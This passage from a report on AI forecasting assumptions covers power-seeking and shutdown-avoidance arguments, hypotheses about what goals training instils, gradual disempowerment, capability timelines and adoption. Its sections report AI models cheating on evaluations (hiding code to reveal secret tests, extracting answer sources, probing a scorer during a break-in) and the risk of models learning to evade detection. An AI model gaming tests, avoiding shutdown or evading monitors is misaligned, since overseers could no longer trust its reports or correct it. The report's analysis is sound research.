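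Shutdown is the most important application. Suppose an agent can end up switched off or in any of *k* other final states, and cares only about its average reward in the long run. If all the rewards differ, being switched off is optimal only when the "off" state has the highest reward, which happens in 1/(*k* + 1) of the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states. With three other final states, avoiding shutdown is optimal in three-quarters of the shuffles. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves a lower bound of three-quarters for an example from the original paper, and suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

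The theorem applies to optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left learned policies to future work. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers learned policies in a separate chapter. The gap between the two is wide because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well in the situations the model met, and the result need not be the best policy for any simple reward function. The theorem also concerns the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown, but developers do not choose reward functions at random. If they train an agent to stop on request, they are deliberately looking for one of the minority that favours stopping. The theorem is a good reason to expect trouble if nobody considers shutdown when choosing the reward, but it is not evidence of how often developers who do consider it will fail.

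The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to the thesis even for ideally rational agents. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he gives an agent random desires and uses decision theory to work out which choices it would favour. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that these results support a forecast of catastrophe weakly at best.

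A defender of Bostrom can reply that the third bias covers much of what worries people, because an agent that is running and has money usually has more choices than one that is switched off. The defender can also reply that real agents will not have random desires, because companies want agents that finish long and difficult projects, and access and resources help with most of those. Both replies have some force, but they rely on facts about particular environments and commercial demand, so the argument no longer covers every goal-directed system.

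*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), following Gallow among others, distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Arguments for existential risk such as Joe Carlsmith's, in which he assigns a probability to each step, need the still stronger claim that many agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

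That would require badly misaligned agents, and Thorstad doubts that the known cases of misalignment are evidence of such agents. In one case, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad notes that many such examples involve very simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. When he told GPT-4o, already an old model, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. The refusal is good evidence that the model knows what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do under pressure to finish a task, since a system can understand an instruction and still not follow it.

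### What training might leave behind

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, considers six hypotheses about what Agent-3, the scenario's automated engineer, would pursue. It starts from an assumed training process instead of an arbitrary goal. Almost all the scoring in this process is automatic, and about 95% of the research effort goes into making the model better at its tasks. Written principles, called the Spec, affect only a small part of the training.

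The first assumption is that the agent follows *the written specification*. The company trains it to do so, and this training may work. But the graders can make mistakes. If they reward an answer for looking honest, training will reinforce the appearance of honesty, whatever the specification requires.

Under the second hypothesis, the agent follows *the developers' intentions* even where they differ from the Spec's text. A capable model can tell what the developers meant, but hundreds of employees may have meant different things. Their intentions also affect training much less directly than the Spec does, because the graders at least read the Spec.

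The third possibility is that the model follows *an unintended version* of the text or the intentions. Some principles may survive training while others do not. Following a rule against threatening users never lowers the model's training score, but following a rule against helping with unethical projects sometimes does. A principle can also keep its wording while its meaning loosens, so that "always be honest" comes to permit convenient half-truths. One objection is that a model that has drifted from the Spec may have no reason to keep thinking in the Spec's terms.

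The fourth hypothesis is that the model aims at *reward*, meaning a high score in training. The argument is that a model with any other aim will sometimes score lower than one that aims only at the score, and training will correct the difference. Kokotajlo gives several objections. Conflicts between the score and the model's other aims may be too rare to matter, and few humans are obsessed with their own brain's reward signal. A careful safety team could also expose a reward-seeker by offering it a high score for something the Spec plainly forbids.

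*Proxies and instrumental goals* come fifth. In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network still went to the corner. Aiming for the corner had scored just as well in training and was apparently easier to learn. An agent might come to seek information or resources for their own sake in a similar way. At first it would seek them because they help with its tasks, but working out that connection each time takes computation, so training might gradually remove the reasoning while the agent keeps seeking them. Unlike Omohundro's fourth step, this route to power-seeking doesn't need a utility maximiser. The counterargument is that following the Spec also scores well, so it isn't clear why training should favour a stranger proxy.

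The last hypothesis covers *everything else*. A model might take its character from science fiction about AI, or reason its way to a moral view nobody intended. Kokotajlo cites a preliminary result in which models trained on documents about cheating for reward became more likely to cheat. But for most specific goals in this group, it is hard to explain why training would produce them.

To compare the hypotheses, suppose the firm's assistant is moving the firm to a new software supplier. It has cancelled the old contract but has not yet signed the new one when the manager writes "stop". Under the Spec, the assistant must take no further action after such a message. The predictions in the table follow from Kokotajlo's definitions. The percentages show how likely he and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, thought each hypothesis was to feature prominently in Agent-3's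 behaviour.

| Hypothesis | What the assistant does | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Halts immediately and silently, leaving the firm without a supplier | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | Halts, but warns the manager about the gap | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version of either | Takes "stop" to mean "start nothing new" and completes the move | 70% | 40% | 50% |
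| Reward | Does whatever would have scored best in training, which may be finishing | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and instrumental goals | Finishes if it has come to value completed tasks, or halts but keeps its access | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Everything else | Depends on the character or values it has acquired | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because several hypotheses can be true together. All three forecasters put at least 80% on "if-else" mixtures, where an agent pursues one goal in some circumstances and a different goal in all others. An assistant of that kind might stop when a user says "stop" but carry on when the user says "I'm not sure about this". Tests that use only clear commands would then overestimate how reliably it stops.

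Kokotajlo and Larsen both worked on *AI 2027*, but Kokotajlo put the probability that AIs would end up pursuing reward at 50%, and Larsen put it at 5%. A scenario needs specific goals for its AIs, so *AI 2027* gives Agent-3 a distorted version of the Spec and Agent-4 proxies and instrumental goals. A reader who expects AIs to mostly follow their written specification can accept the scenario's whole account of technical progress and still reject its ending.

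### Losing influence without a power-seeker

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without an AI system resisting or evading them, unlike the forecasts discussed so far. Economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed people to function. Firms needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, these institutions depend less on people, and votes and consumer choices have less influence. Losing influence in one area can then speed up its loss in another, for example when wealth from automated firms shapes politics.

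In this story, the firm's assistant stops whenever someone tells it to. But after some years nobody at the firm understands the contracts well enough to know when to stop it, and a firm that often stopped its assistant would lose business to one that didn't. Testing the assistant for obedience would not reveal this problem.

The forecast still assumes something about motivation, that AI systems serve whoever operates them and do not protect people's influence in general. If assistants reliably warned people that they were giving up something they would later want, and people listened, the decline in human influence might stop. But the forecast depends mostly on assumptions about competition and about whether governments act in time. Rejecting every argument that AI systems will seek power therefore does not rule out a permanent loss of human influence.

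### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The OpenAI models that wrote "let's hack" while cheating on their grading behaved as the reward hypothesis predicts. The Claude Code results from Qu and colleagues look more like an if-else mixture, because the agent followed explicit limits but often crossed unstated ones. The cause could equally be a lack of information, since an agent that does not know the limits can cross them whatever its goals are.

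The most serious case so far is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, during a cyber evaluation. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. METR judged in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than stealing the answers.

The reward hypothesis predicts an interest in the scorer, but an agent that cared only about its score should also have wanted the answers, unless it expected to be caught using them. The proxy hypothesis fits about as well. If learning how graders work had often helped in training, agents could have come to seek that knowledge even when they did not need it. Bostrom's thesis also fits, since information helps with almost any goal. Another explanation that fits is that the agents read an instruction to do well in the evaluation in an unintended way. The incident counts most clearly against the hypotheses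 that the agents reliably follow written limits or their developers' intentions, though an evaluation that asks agents to attack systems is an unusual place to test either.

When several hypotheses predict the same behaviour, observing it changes their relative probabilities very little. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster considers only the reward and proxy hypotheses and thinks them equally likely. If the behaviour has a probability of 0.3 under the reward hypothesis and 0.2 under the proxy hypothesis, observing it should raise the forecaster's probability for the reward hypothesis from 50% to 60%.

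The 700 participants provide much less evidence than 700 independent observations would, because they shared a message board where one agent's idea could spread to hundreds of others. About 500 agents did not join, which suggests that circumstances mattered as well as any goal all the agents shared. METR also had to infer the motive from what the agents wrote and did, and agents can leave their reasons out of their written reasoning.

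Experiments that distinguish between the hypotheses would be more informative than another incident of the same kind. Developers could offer a high score for an act that the written rules clearly forbid, or interrupt agents at different points in a task and record what they finish. They could also tell an agent clearly that nobody will score its work. If it kept investigating the scorer anyway, that would be evidence that it is motivated by a proxy rather than by reward.

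## Assumptions about capability

Forecasts need assumptions about capability as well as tendencies, because an agent with a strong tendency to investigate its grader does little harm if it cannot get past a login page. Phrases such as "human-level AI" usually merge three assumptions about capability: the hardest work a system can do at all (level), the share of its attempts that succeed (reliability), and how quickly both improve (speed). The firm's assistant, for example, might be able to negotiate a software contract but get acceptable terms only six times in ten. A manager would then read every contract, and how long she keeps doing so would depend on how fast the success rate rises.

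### The level, and who defines it

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues when machines would reach various milestones, two of which sound almost alike (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided machines outperform humans at every possible task | 2027 | 2047 |
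| All occupations are fully automatable | 2037 | 2116 |

Someone who starts work at 18 in 2026 would be 39 at the median date for machines outperforming people at every task, and almost certainly dead by the median date for every occupation becoming automatable. Yet an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should also be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That does not fit the wording well, because "automatable" describes what machines could do, whether or not any employer uses them. More likely, respondents answer differently when they picture surgeons and teachers than when they picture tasks in the abstract. Sarma and colleagues note that framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even within one definition.

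The gap between the definitions is also much smaller for the earliest plausible date (10 years) than for the central estimate (69 years). Planners can therefore mostly ignore the choice of definition if they are concerned with the earliest plausible date, but not if they want a central estimate.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the median forecast for occupations moved 48 years earlier. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the next round, and its subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Respondents answered in 2024, so their views predate most of the agents people use now.

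A single capability level also doesn't show which abilities a system has. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, scores AI on nine abilities from language to robotics, with 5 as roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses these scores to describe systems with uneven abilities. Its "Forgetful AI" is creative and good at checking its own reasoning, but tends to fail when a task requires it to retain something that was not in its training data. People working with it would have to keep track of that information themselves. "Digital-Only AI" doesn't have this weakness but can barely handle physical objects, so it would compete for accountants' work long before plumbers' work.

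Forecasts also depend on the standard for success. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend persists, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. That forecast can be right even if machines do not outperform humans at everything until the 2040s, because it covers only text and requires only "minimally sufficient quality".

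### Time horizons and supervision

METR's time horizon puts level and reliability into one measure. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and records how consistently it finishes each one. METR then fits a curve that relates success to the time a skilled person needs. One way to write such a curve is

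P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon says nothing about how long the model itself runs. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 217 minutes at 50% success but only 26 minutes at 80%. Putting both figures into the formula gives β ≈ 0.65, which implies a horizon of about seven and a half minutes at 90% and roughly 11 seconds at 99%. Two data points cannot support the 99% estimate, but they show how quickly the usable task length shrinks as the required reliability rises.

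The difference matters to whoever has to supervise the system. Suppose a person checks every result, which takes c minutes, and redoes the failures. With a success rate p, the average human time per task is c + (1 − p)t, so delegating saves time only if

c < p × t

For GPT-5, the check must take less than about 108 minutes on a 217-minute task and less than about 21 minutes on a 26-minute task. Checks are often that quick for a program that either runs or doesn't, but less often for legal advice. The formula also assumes that the check catches every failure and that the only loss from a failure is the time needed to redo the task. Neither assumption holds if, for example, the assistant wrongly cancels a contract before anyone checks its work.

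A firm also cannot avoid the problem by dividing a long job into short tasks. If a job has eight steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, and nobody checks the work between steps, the whole job succeeds 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% of the time. Somebody therefore has to check after each step, perhaps every half hour. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, judge that even 80% is probably too low for autonomous deployment in many professional settings. They add that the benchmark tasks omit much of what makes real work messy, such as incomplete information and coordination with others.

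The success rate a forecaster requires changes the forecast date. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about eight times its 80% horizon, a gap of three doublings. If horizons double every seven months, the long-run pace that Hobbs and colleagues use, a forecast that requires 80% success comes true about 21 months after one that requires 50%. Recent progress has been faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the best 80% horizon had reached 1.5 hours by April 2026. That implies a doubling time of under five months, though METR revised its tasks in between.

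The institute asked when a model would reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records), and 2037 among the public. If the 1.5-hour horizon doubled even as slowly as every seven months, it would reach eight hours in about September 2027. All three medians were later, so the groups were assuming a slowdown, or some difficulty with longer tasks that does not appear in the trend.

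### When the model cheats

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and could not settle on a number. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

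| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

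In this report, cheating counts as a matter of motivation because it concerns what the model tends to do. Yet the capability figure changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR scores it. If METR scores a cheating attempt as a failure, it assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, though nobody knows whether it could have. If METR scores the attempt as a success, it treats finding the answer key as equivalent to doing the work.

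The right figure to use depends on the forecast. A firm that wants working software gains nothing from a program that passes its tests by a trick, so the lowest figure is the best guide to useful output. A forecast of what the model could do against a poorly secured system should also consider the skill it showed in cheating. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. Some of that evidence came from OpenAI. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

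The figure for a later model with no detected cheating would be tidier but not necessarily more accurate. METR warns that if detected cheating becomes much rarer, models may have learned to evade detection. Undetected cheating would count as success and raise the measured horizon.

### Takeoff and bottlenecks

Writers who agree on how capable and reliable AI will be can still disagree about how much time people will have to respond. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough to pass laws, see how they work and amend them. A moderate one lasts months or years, so people could respond, but mostly with the institutions and plans they already had. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so only preparations made beforehand would matter. The events of *AI 2027* take months, so they count as moderate on this scale.

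Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different test in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades, so even a "slow" takeoff would transform most people's lives. People would still have several years of living with powerful but imperfect AI before the most rapid change, and could write rules in response to failures they had seen. If the takeoff is fast by this test, the economy may look fairly normal until shortly before output doubles in a single year.

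Christiano and Bostrom use different measures to define takeoff speed, so the same future can be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. Two forecasters who both predict a "slow takeoff" may therefore disagree by decades about how long it will last.

The argument for a very rapid takeoff is usually that AI will automate AI research. The main counterargument is that some parts of research will stay slow. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

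1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes 80% of research work 30 times as fast (f = 0.8, s = 30), research as a whole goes 4.4 times as fast, and even an infinite s would make it only 5 times as fast. The remaining 20% might include building data centres or waiting for large training runs to finish. Bengio and colleagues note that it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm really improves a model. They also expect the cost of the largest training runs to rise from about $500 million to between $1 billion and $10 billion, which investors will pay only if revenue follows.

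Automated researchers might get round a bottleneck, for example by learning more from smaller experiments. Hobbs and colleagues cite conflicting analyses of whether computing power would be one. According to one analysis, the most important algorithmic advances bring little benefit until models are large, which would make computing power a hard limit. According to another, limits on computing power are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years' progress would happen in two within the next few years. Superforecasters gave 8%, or 18% assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

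Researchers in the field are divided too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. With only 25 interviews, it is hard to tell whether this is because company staff know more about what their systems can do or because people who expect explosive growth are more likely to join those companies.

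Even with persistent bottlenecks, progress would be fast, since a fivefold speedup fits five years of research into one. Governments could act on the bottlenecks, because power stations and chip factories take years to build and are hard to hide. Workers might also get some notice. Mertens and colleagues found that performance rose gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of abrupt jumps confined to narrow groups of tasks. People would therefore see AI do their work passably before it did the work well. But the data end in 2025, so they can't be used to determine what would happen if AI took over most AI research.

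### Four paths to 2030

The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues sets out four scenarios that differ mainly in the assumed speed of AI progress. Bengio and colleagues adopted them for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The last column shows the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that the best systems would complete in half of their attempts by mid-2030.

| Scenario | Premise about progress | People's part in the work | Task length in 2030 |
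|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Existing methods hit fundamental limits soon after 2025, or investment collapses | Write detailed prompts, supply the context and review the results | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling of task length takes 30% longer than the last | Define clear tasks, give guidance and review important decisions | 48 hours |
| Progress continues | Task length keeps doubling every seven months | Set the direction and the limits | 576 hours |
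| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Collaborate where necessary with systems that pursue and revise broad goals | Over 730 hours |

Hobbs and colleagues give the longer figures as "2 days", "24 days" and "more than 1 month". These are easy to misread because they count 24 hours per day, as their 43,830-minute month shows. The 24 days equal 72 eight-hour workdays, or more than three months of full-time work.

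In the first scenario, AI remains a tool that people have to adapt to. It loses track during long tasks and cannot join smoothly in a conversation among several people. If progress slows, systems become what Bengio and colleagues call "useful assistants", which can browse the web or have limited dealings with a supplier on someone's behalf. Continued progress produces "expert collaborators", which maintain long-term relationships with many people and learn on the job to some extent. A person might discuss a collaborator's aims with it and see the result weeks later. In the fourth scenario, systems are like remote workers who match or surpass humans at cognitive tasks. People can choose to direct them, but the systems don't technically need direction, and people usually still do better mainly at physical work.

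The acceleration premise can hold only for a while, because it implies that task length would become infinite in under six years. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary. The scenario would arrive in 2027 with a 30% reduction, in 2034 with a 3% reduction, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

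Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios. The experts they consulted mostly expected something like the second or third scenario but considered a wide range plausible. Their information ended in October 2025, and the stall scenario already looks out of date on software. Even METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, is well above the 4 hours that this scenario allows for 2030. The estimate is 71 hours if the cheating attempts are discarded, which also exceeds the 2030 figure for slowing progress. A plateau could still come later, as Hobbs and colleagues allow, but people would then be living with more capable systems than the stall scenario describes. This may not be true of robotics or social skills, which METR's coding tasks do not measure.

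### What more computing power cannot predict

All of these scenarios leave open how capable AI systems can become. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, argues that the difficulty of prediction limits how much power any agent can gain over others. He starts from Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, and defines it as having an effective answer to every move an opponent could make. An agent with that advantage would have to predict an entire open system, one that outside disturbances can always affect. It would have to foresee the weather, accidents and everyone else's decisions.

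More computing power improves prediction less than one might expect, because the computation required for many problems grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each further step of prediction multiplies the possibilities by ten, for example, a thousandfold increase in computing power lets an agent foresee only three more steps. Takahashi concludes that a small lead in intelligence does not bring dominance, and that an agent would need orders of magnitude more computing power than any rival to achieve it. The agent also could not quickly develop better hardware through reasoning alone, because hardware that relies on new physical effects requires experiments, and those take as long as the physical processes involved.

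However, an agent may not need to predict everything. It can react quickly instead of planning far ahead, or make its surroundings more predictable, as people do when they build roads and sign contracts. Humans came to dominate other animals without being able to forecast the weather a month ahead. Takahashi also allows that an agent could gain a temporary lead by luck and make it permanent before others caught up. His argument is therefore strongest against scenarios in which a single system outwits the world by intelligence alone. It gives little reason to expect limits on AI in narrower settings such as a computer network, where an attacker can try again after each failure.

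If the limit holds, Takahashi expects an "ecosystem" of many agents that depend on each other and on people. No agent would rule the others, but people could not switch off the whole network because they would rely on it as they rely on the power grid.

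## Assumptions about how people respond

People will depend on Takahashi's network of agents as they do on the power grid only if they first adopt the agents, trust them and let them act. His forecast therefore needs assumptions about people as well as about the limits of prediction. Any other forecast of AI-human interaction also needs assumptions about people, however much the forecaster knows about the system.

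Suppose two forecasters have the same complete description of the firm's contract assistant, including how often it oversteps. One expects 60% of firms to adopt the assistant and half of those to let it cancel contracts without asking. The other expects 20% to adopt it and a tenth of those to allow that. The first predicts unattended cancellations at 30% of firms and the second at 2%. Further testing of the assistant would not narrow this gap, because the forecasters disagree only about how firms will respond to it.

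Regulation and resistance can also change the result. A regulator might require a signature for each cancellation, suppliers might block automated customers, and employees who fear for their jobs might withhold the passwords. A manager might also trust the assistant too little and check work that needs no checking, or trust it too much and approve its requests unread.

### From a capability to its effects

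Sarma and colleagues' three stages, in which a capability exists, then people deploy it, and then society changes, help to separate assumptions about people from assumptions about technology. A forecast of the last stage is a date plus two delays:

date of social effects = date of capability + time to deployment + time from deployment to effects

In an invented example, an engineer expects human-level AI in 2030, deployment two years later and large effects on work three years after that, in 2035. An economist also expects human-level AI in 2030, but she allows five years for deployment and 15 more for the effects, so she predicts large effects in 2050. A critic of current methods doesn't expect human-level AI until 2040 but agrees with the engineer about the delays, so he predicts large effects in 2045. Someone who saw only the final dates could think the economist was the most doubtful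 about the technology, although she and the engineer expect human-level AI in the same year.

Sarma and colleagues call people in the economist's position "economic skeptics". These skeptics may expect delays because robots and factories take time to build, regulators intervene, or workers and the public object. They also point out that reorganising a firm is costly and can lower productivity before raising it.

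The decades it took factories to benefit from electricity are an uncertain guide to these delays. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rearranging a factory around electric motors. The delays also depend partly on the AI system. A very capable one might shorten them by helping with its own deployment, or its developer might prolong them by keeping it in-house for legal or strategic reasons.

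A dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely used, so security measures have to respond to the capability itself. Labour and education policy can follow observed changes in the economy, which leaves more time to adjust.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument for long delays is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to transform the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In his slides for the essay, Narayanan divides this process into new methods, the products that companies build with them, the early adoption of those products, and the later adaptation to them. For example, a language model is a method, and a code editor that uses one is a product. He stresses that the gap between the two is big, and that evaluating a model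 does not show whether products based on it are useful.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of the essay's theses. They include the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can manage the risks by controlling AI systems without aligning them (making them pursue what people want).

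In November 2025, authors from both sides published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It uses "strong AGI" for systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. Most of the remaining differences between the two sides concern how such systems could arise and what would follow.

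| Premise | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| What limits progress | Mainly the speed of AI research, which will rise dramatically once AI automates it | Feedback from the real world, which no laboratory can replace |
| When strong AGI arrives | Median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 from three of the authors | Not soon, and beyond the period people can usefully plan for |
| What benchmark scores show | Some are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | Little about whether AI can do the job a benchmark is meant to represent |
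| What is left for people to do | Very little that strong AGI could not do better or more cheaply | Many jobs for at least 50 years, including controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them |
| What keeps advanced AI safe | Alignment, because other controls will probably fail against superhuman systems | Alignment helps, but so do other controls |

The two sides agree much more about the next few years. Both expect AI to work mostly as a tool until strong AGI exists, and industries to hand over tasks slowly, as they become convinced that the systems are reliable and build new workflows around them. Neither would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. Both say that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, and that rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous. Several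 of the authors had spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the other side that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the results will not be normal. Their assumption that AI will spread slowly is therefore partly an assumption about what it can do. Firms need years to adopt today's AI because they have to redesign work around its weaknesses. A system that learned a new job as well as the best human recruit would require much less redesign. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment, so in their view nobody can fully describe the capability without considering how people respond.

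*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to the essay, discusses why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two works. One difficulty is that the premises in each work support each other, so a forecaster cannot simply average a fast and a slow rate of adoption if each rate applies to a different kind of system.

### What adoption figures can test

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had seen few large-scale deployments of AI agents when it wrote *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI*. It also said generative AI adoption was low in safety-critical areas, where organisations preferred simpler models. Both observations fit the slow-diffusion premise, but they don't measure how fast adoption is growing.

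Even with good measurements of growth, a forecaster needs another assumption about how people will respond to project that growth forward. Suppose the share of firms using AI rises from 20% to 25% in a year. Half of all firms will use AI after five more years if the share keeps rising by five percentage points a year, but after just over three if it keeps growing by a quarter each year. Neither projection measures how much work the firms will hand over to AI, since a firm that drafts one letter a week with a chatbot may count as a user.

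Slow adoption of today's AI would not settle the dispute either, because both sides already expect it and it would be poor evidence about how firms would treat strong AGI. *AI 2027* also does not depend on rapid adoption across the whole economy, because its acceleration begins inside one AI company, where the staff understand the technology and want to use it.

A forecaster testing *AI 2027* would therefore learn more from figures on AI companies' own research than from a national survey of firms. Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. They report that in February 2026 OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself", but that description does not show how much faster the research went. The companies are best placed to measure this, though competition and worries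 about regulation may make them reluctant to share the results.

### Four ways of living with agents

The ICO wrote its scenarios to find out what problems AI agents might create for it. The two main variables were adoption and capability, and the scenarios combined low and high levels of each.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | People and their agents | Main source of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
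| Scarce, simple agents | Low | Low | Enthusiasts and laboratories experiment, and a person checks the results | A few bad failures, where someone gave an agent an unsuitable task |
| Just good enough to be everywhere | Low | High | Correcting the agent becomes a routine part of work and life | Frequent mistakes, including in finance, law and healthcare |
| Agents in waiting | High | Low | Specialists use custom-made agents, while some employees use agents without permission | Misuse of agents that work well |
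| Ubiquitous agents | High | High | People ask an agent instead of using menus, and their agents deal with companies' agents | Agents working as intended, for instance by gathering personal information |

In the second scenario, people adopt agents before the agents are reliable, contrary to the common assumption that they will wait. They might do so because of aggressive marketing, because they don't know about the flaws, or because the results are good enough for them. The firm's manager would then spend part of each week undoing wrong cancellations. She would be supposed to authorise each task and check it at intervals, but the ICO expects some users to skip the checks because supervision is expensive.

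In the third scenario, the same firm might decide not to buy an assistant even though a dependable one is available. Its lawyers might not know who would be liable for a mistake, or its customers might remember the faulty agents of earlier years. Even if the firm banned agents, an employee could use one unofficially. A survey of managers would miss this use, so a forecaster who relied on official adoption figures would underestimate how much people interact with agents.

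Greater capability changes the harms but doesn't remove them. When everyone has a capable agent, anyone can tell theirs to find and combine scattered information about a neighbour or an ex-partner. The agent follows its user's instructions without making a mistake, but the neighbour or ex-partner loses privacy. Forecasts that cover only the relationship between a user and an agent leave out these third parties.

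The ICO also assumes that, even in its high-capability scenarios, agents do not bring radical advances in AI research that make capability grow exponentially. This excludes the central mechanism of *AI 2027* from the start, so the four scenarios cannot count as evidence against that mechanism. The assumption is reasonable for a regulator planning for the near future, but anyone using the scenarios for a longer period would need to reconsider it.

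The two variables are also less separate than they appear in the grid. "Capability" covers reliability and alignment as well as what an agent can do, and the high-capability scenarios assume progress in controlling agents, so a highly skilled agent that was hard to control would not fit any of the four scenarios. Adoption can raise capability, because in the second scenario companies train better agents on the requests early agents receive and the mistakes they make. That scenario might therefore be a stage on the way to the fourth rather than an alternative to it.

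### The same technology in another society

Adoption is only one part of how a society responds to a technology. In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) argue that forecasters need two sets of scenarios, one for how AI develops and one for the world in which it develops. They then "inject" each AI scenario into several societies.

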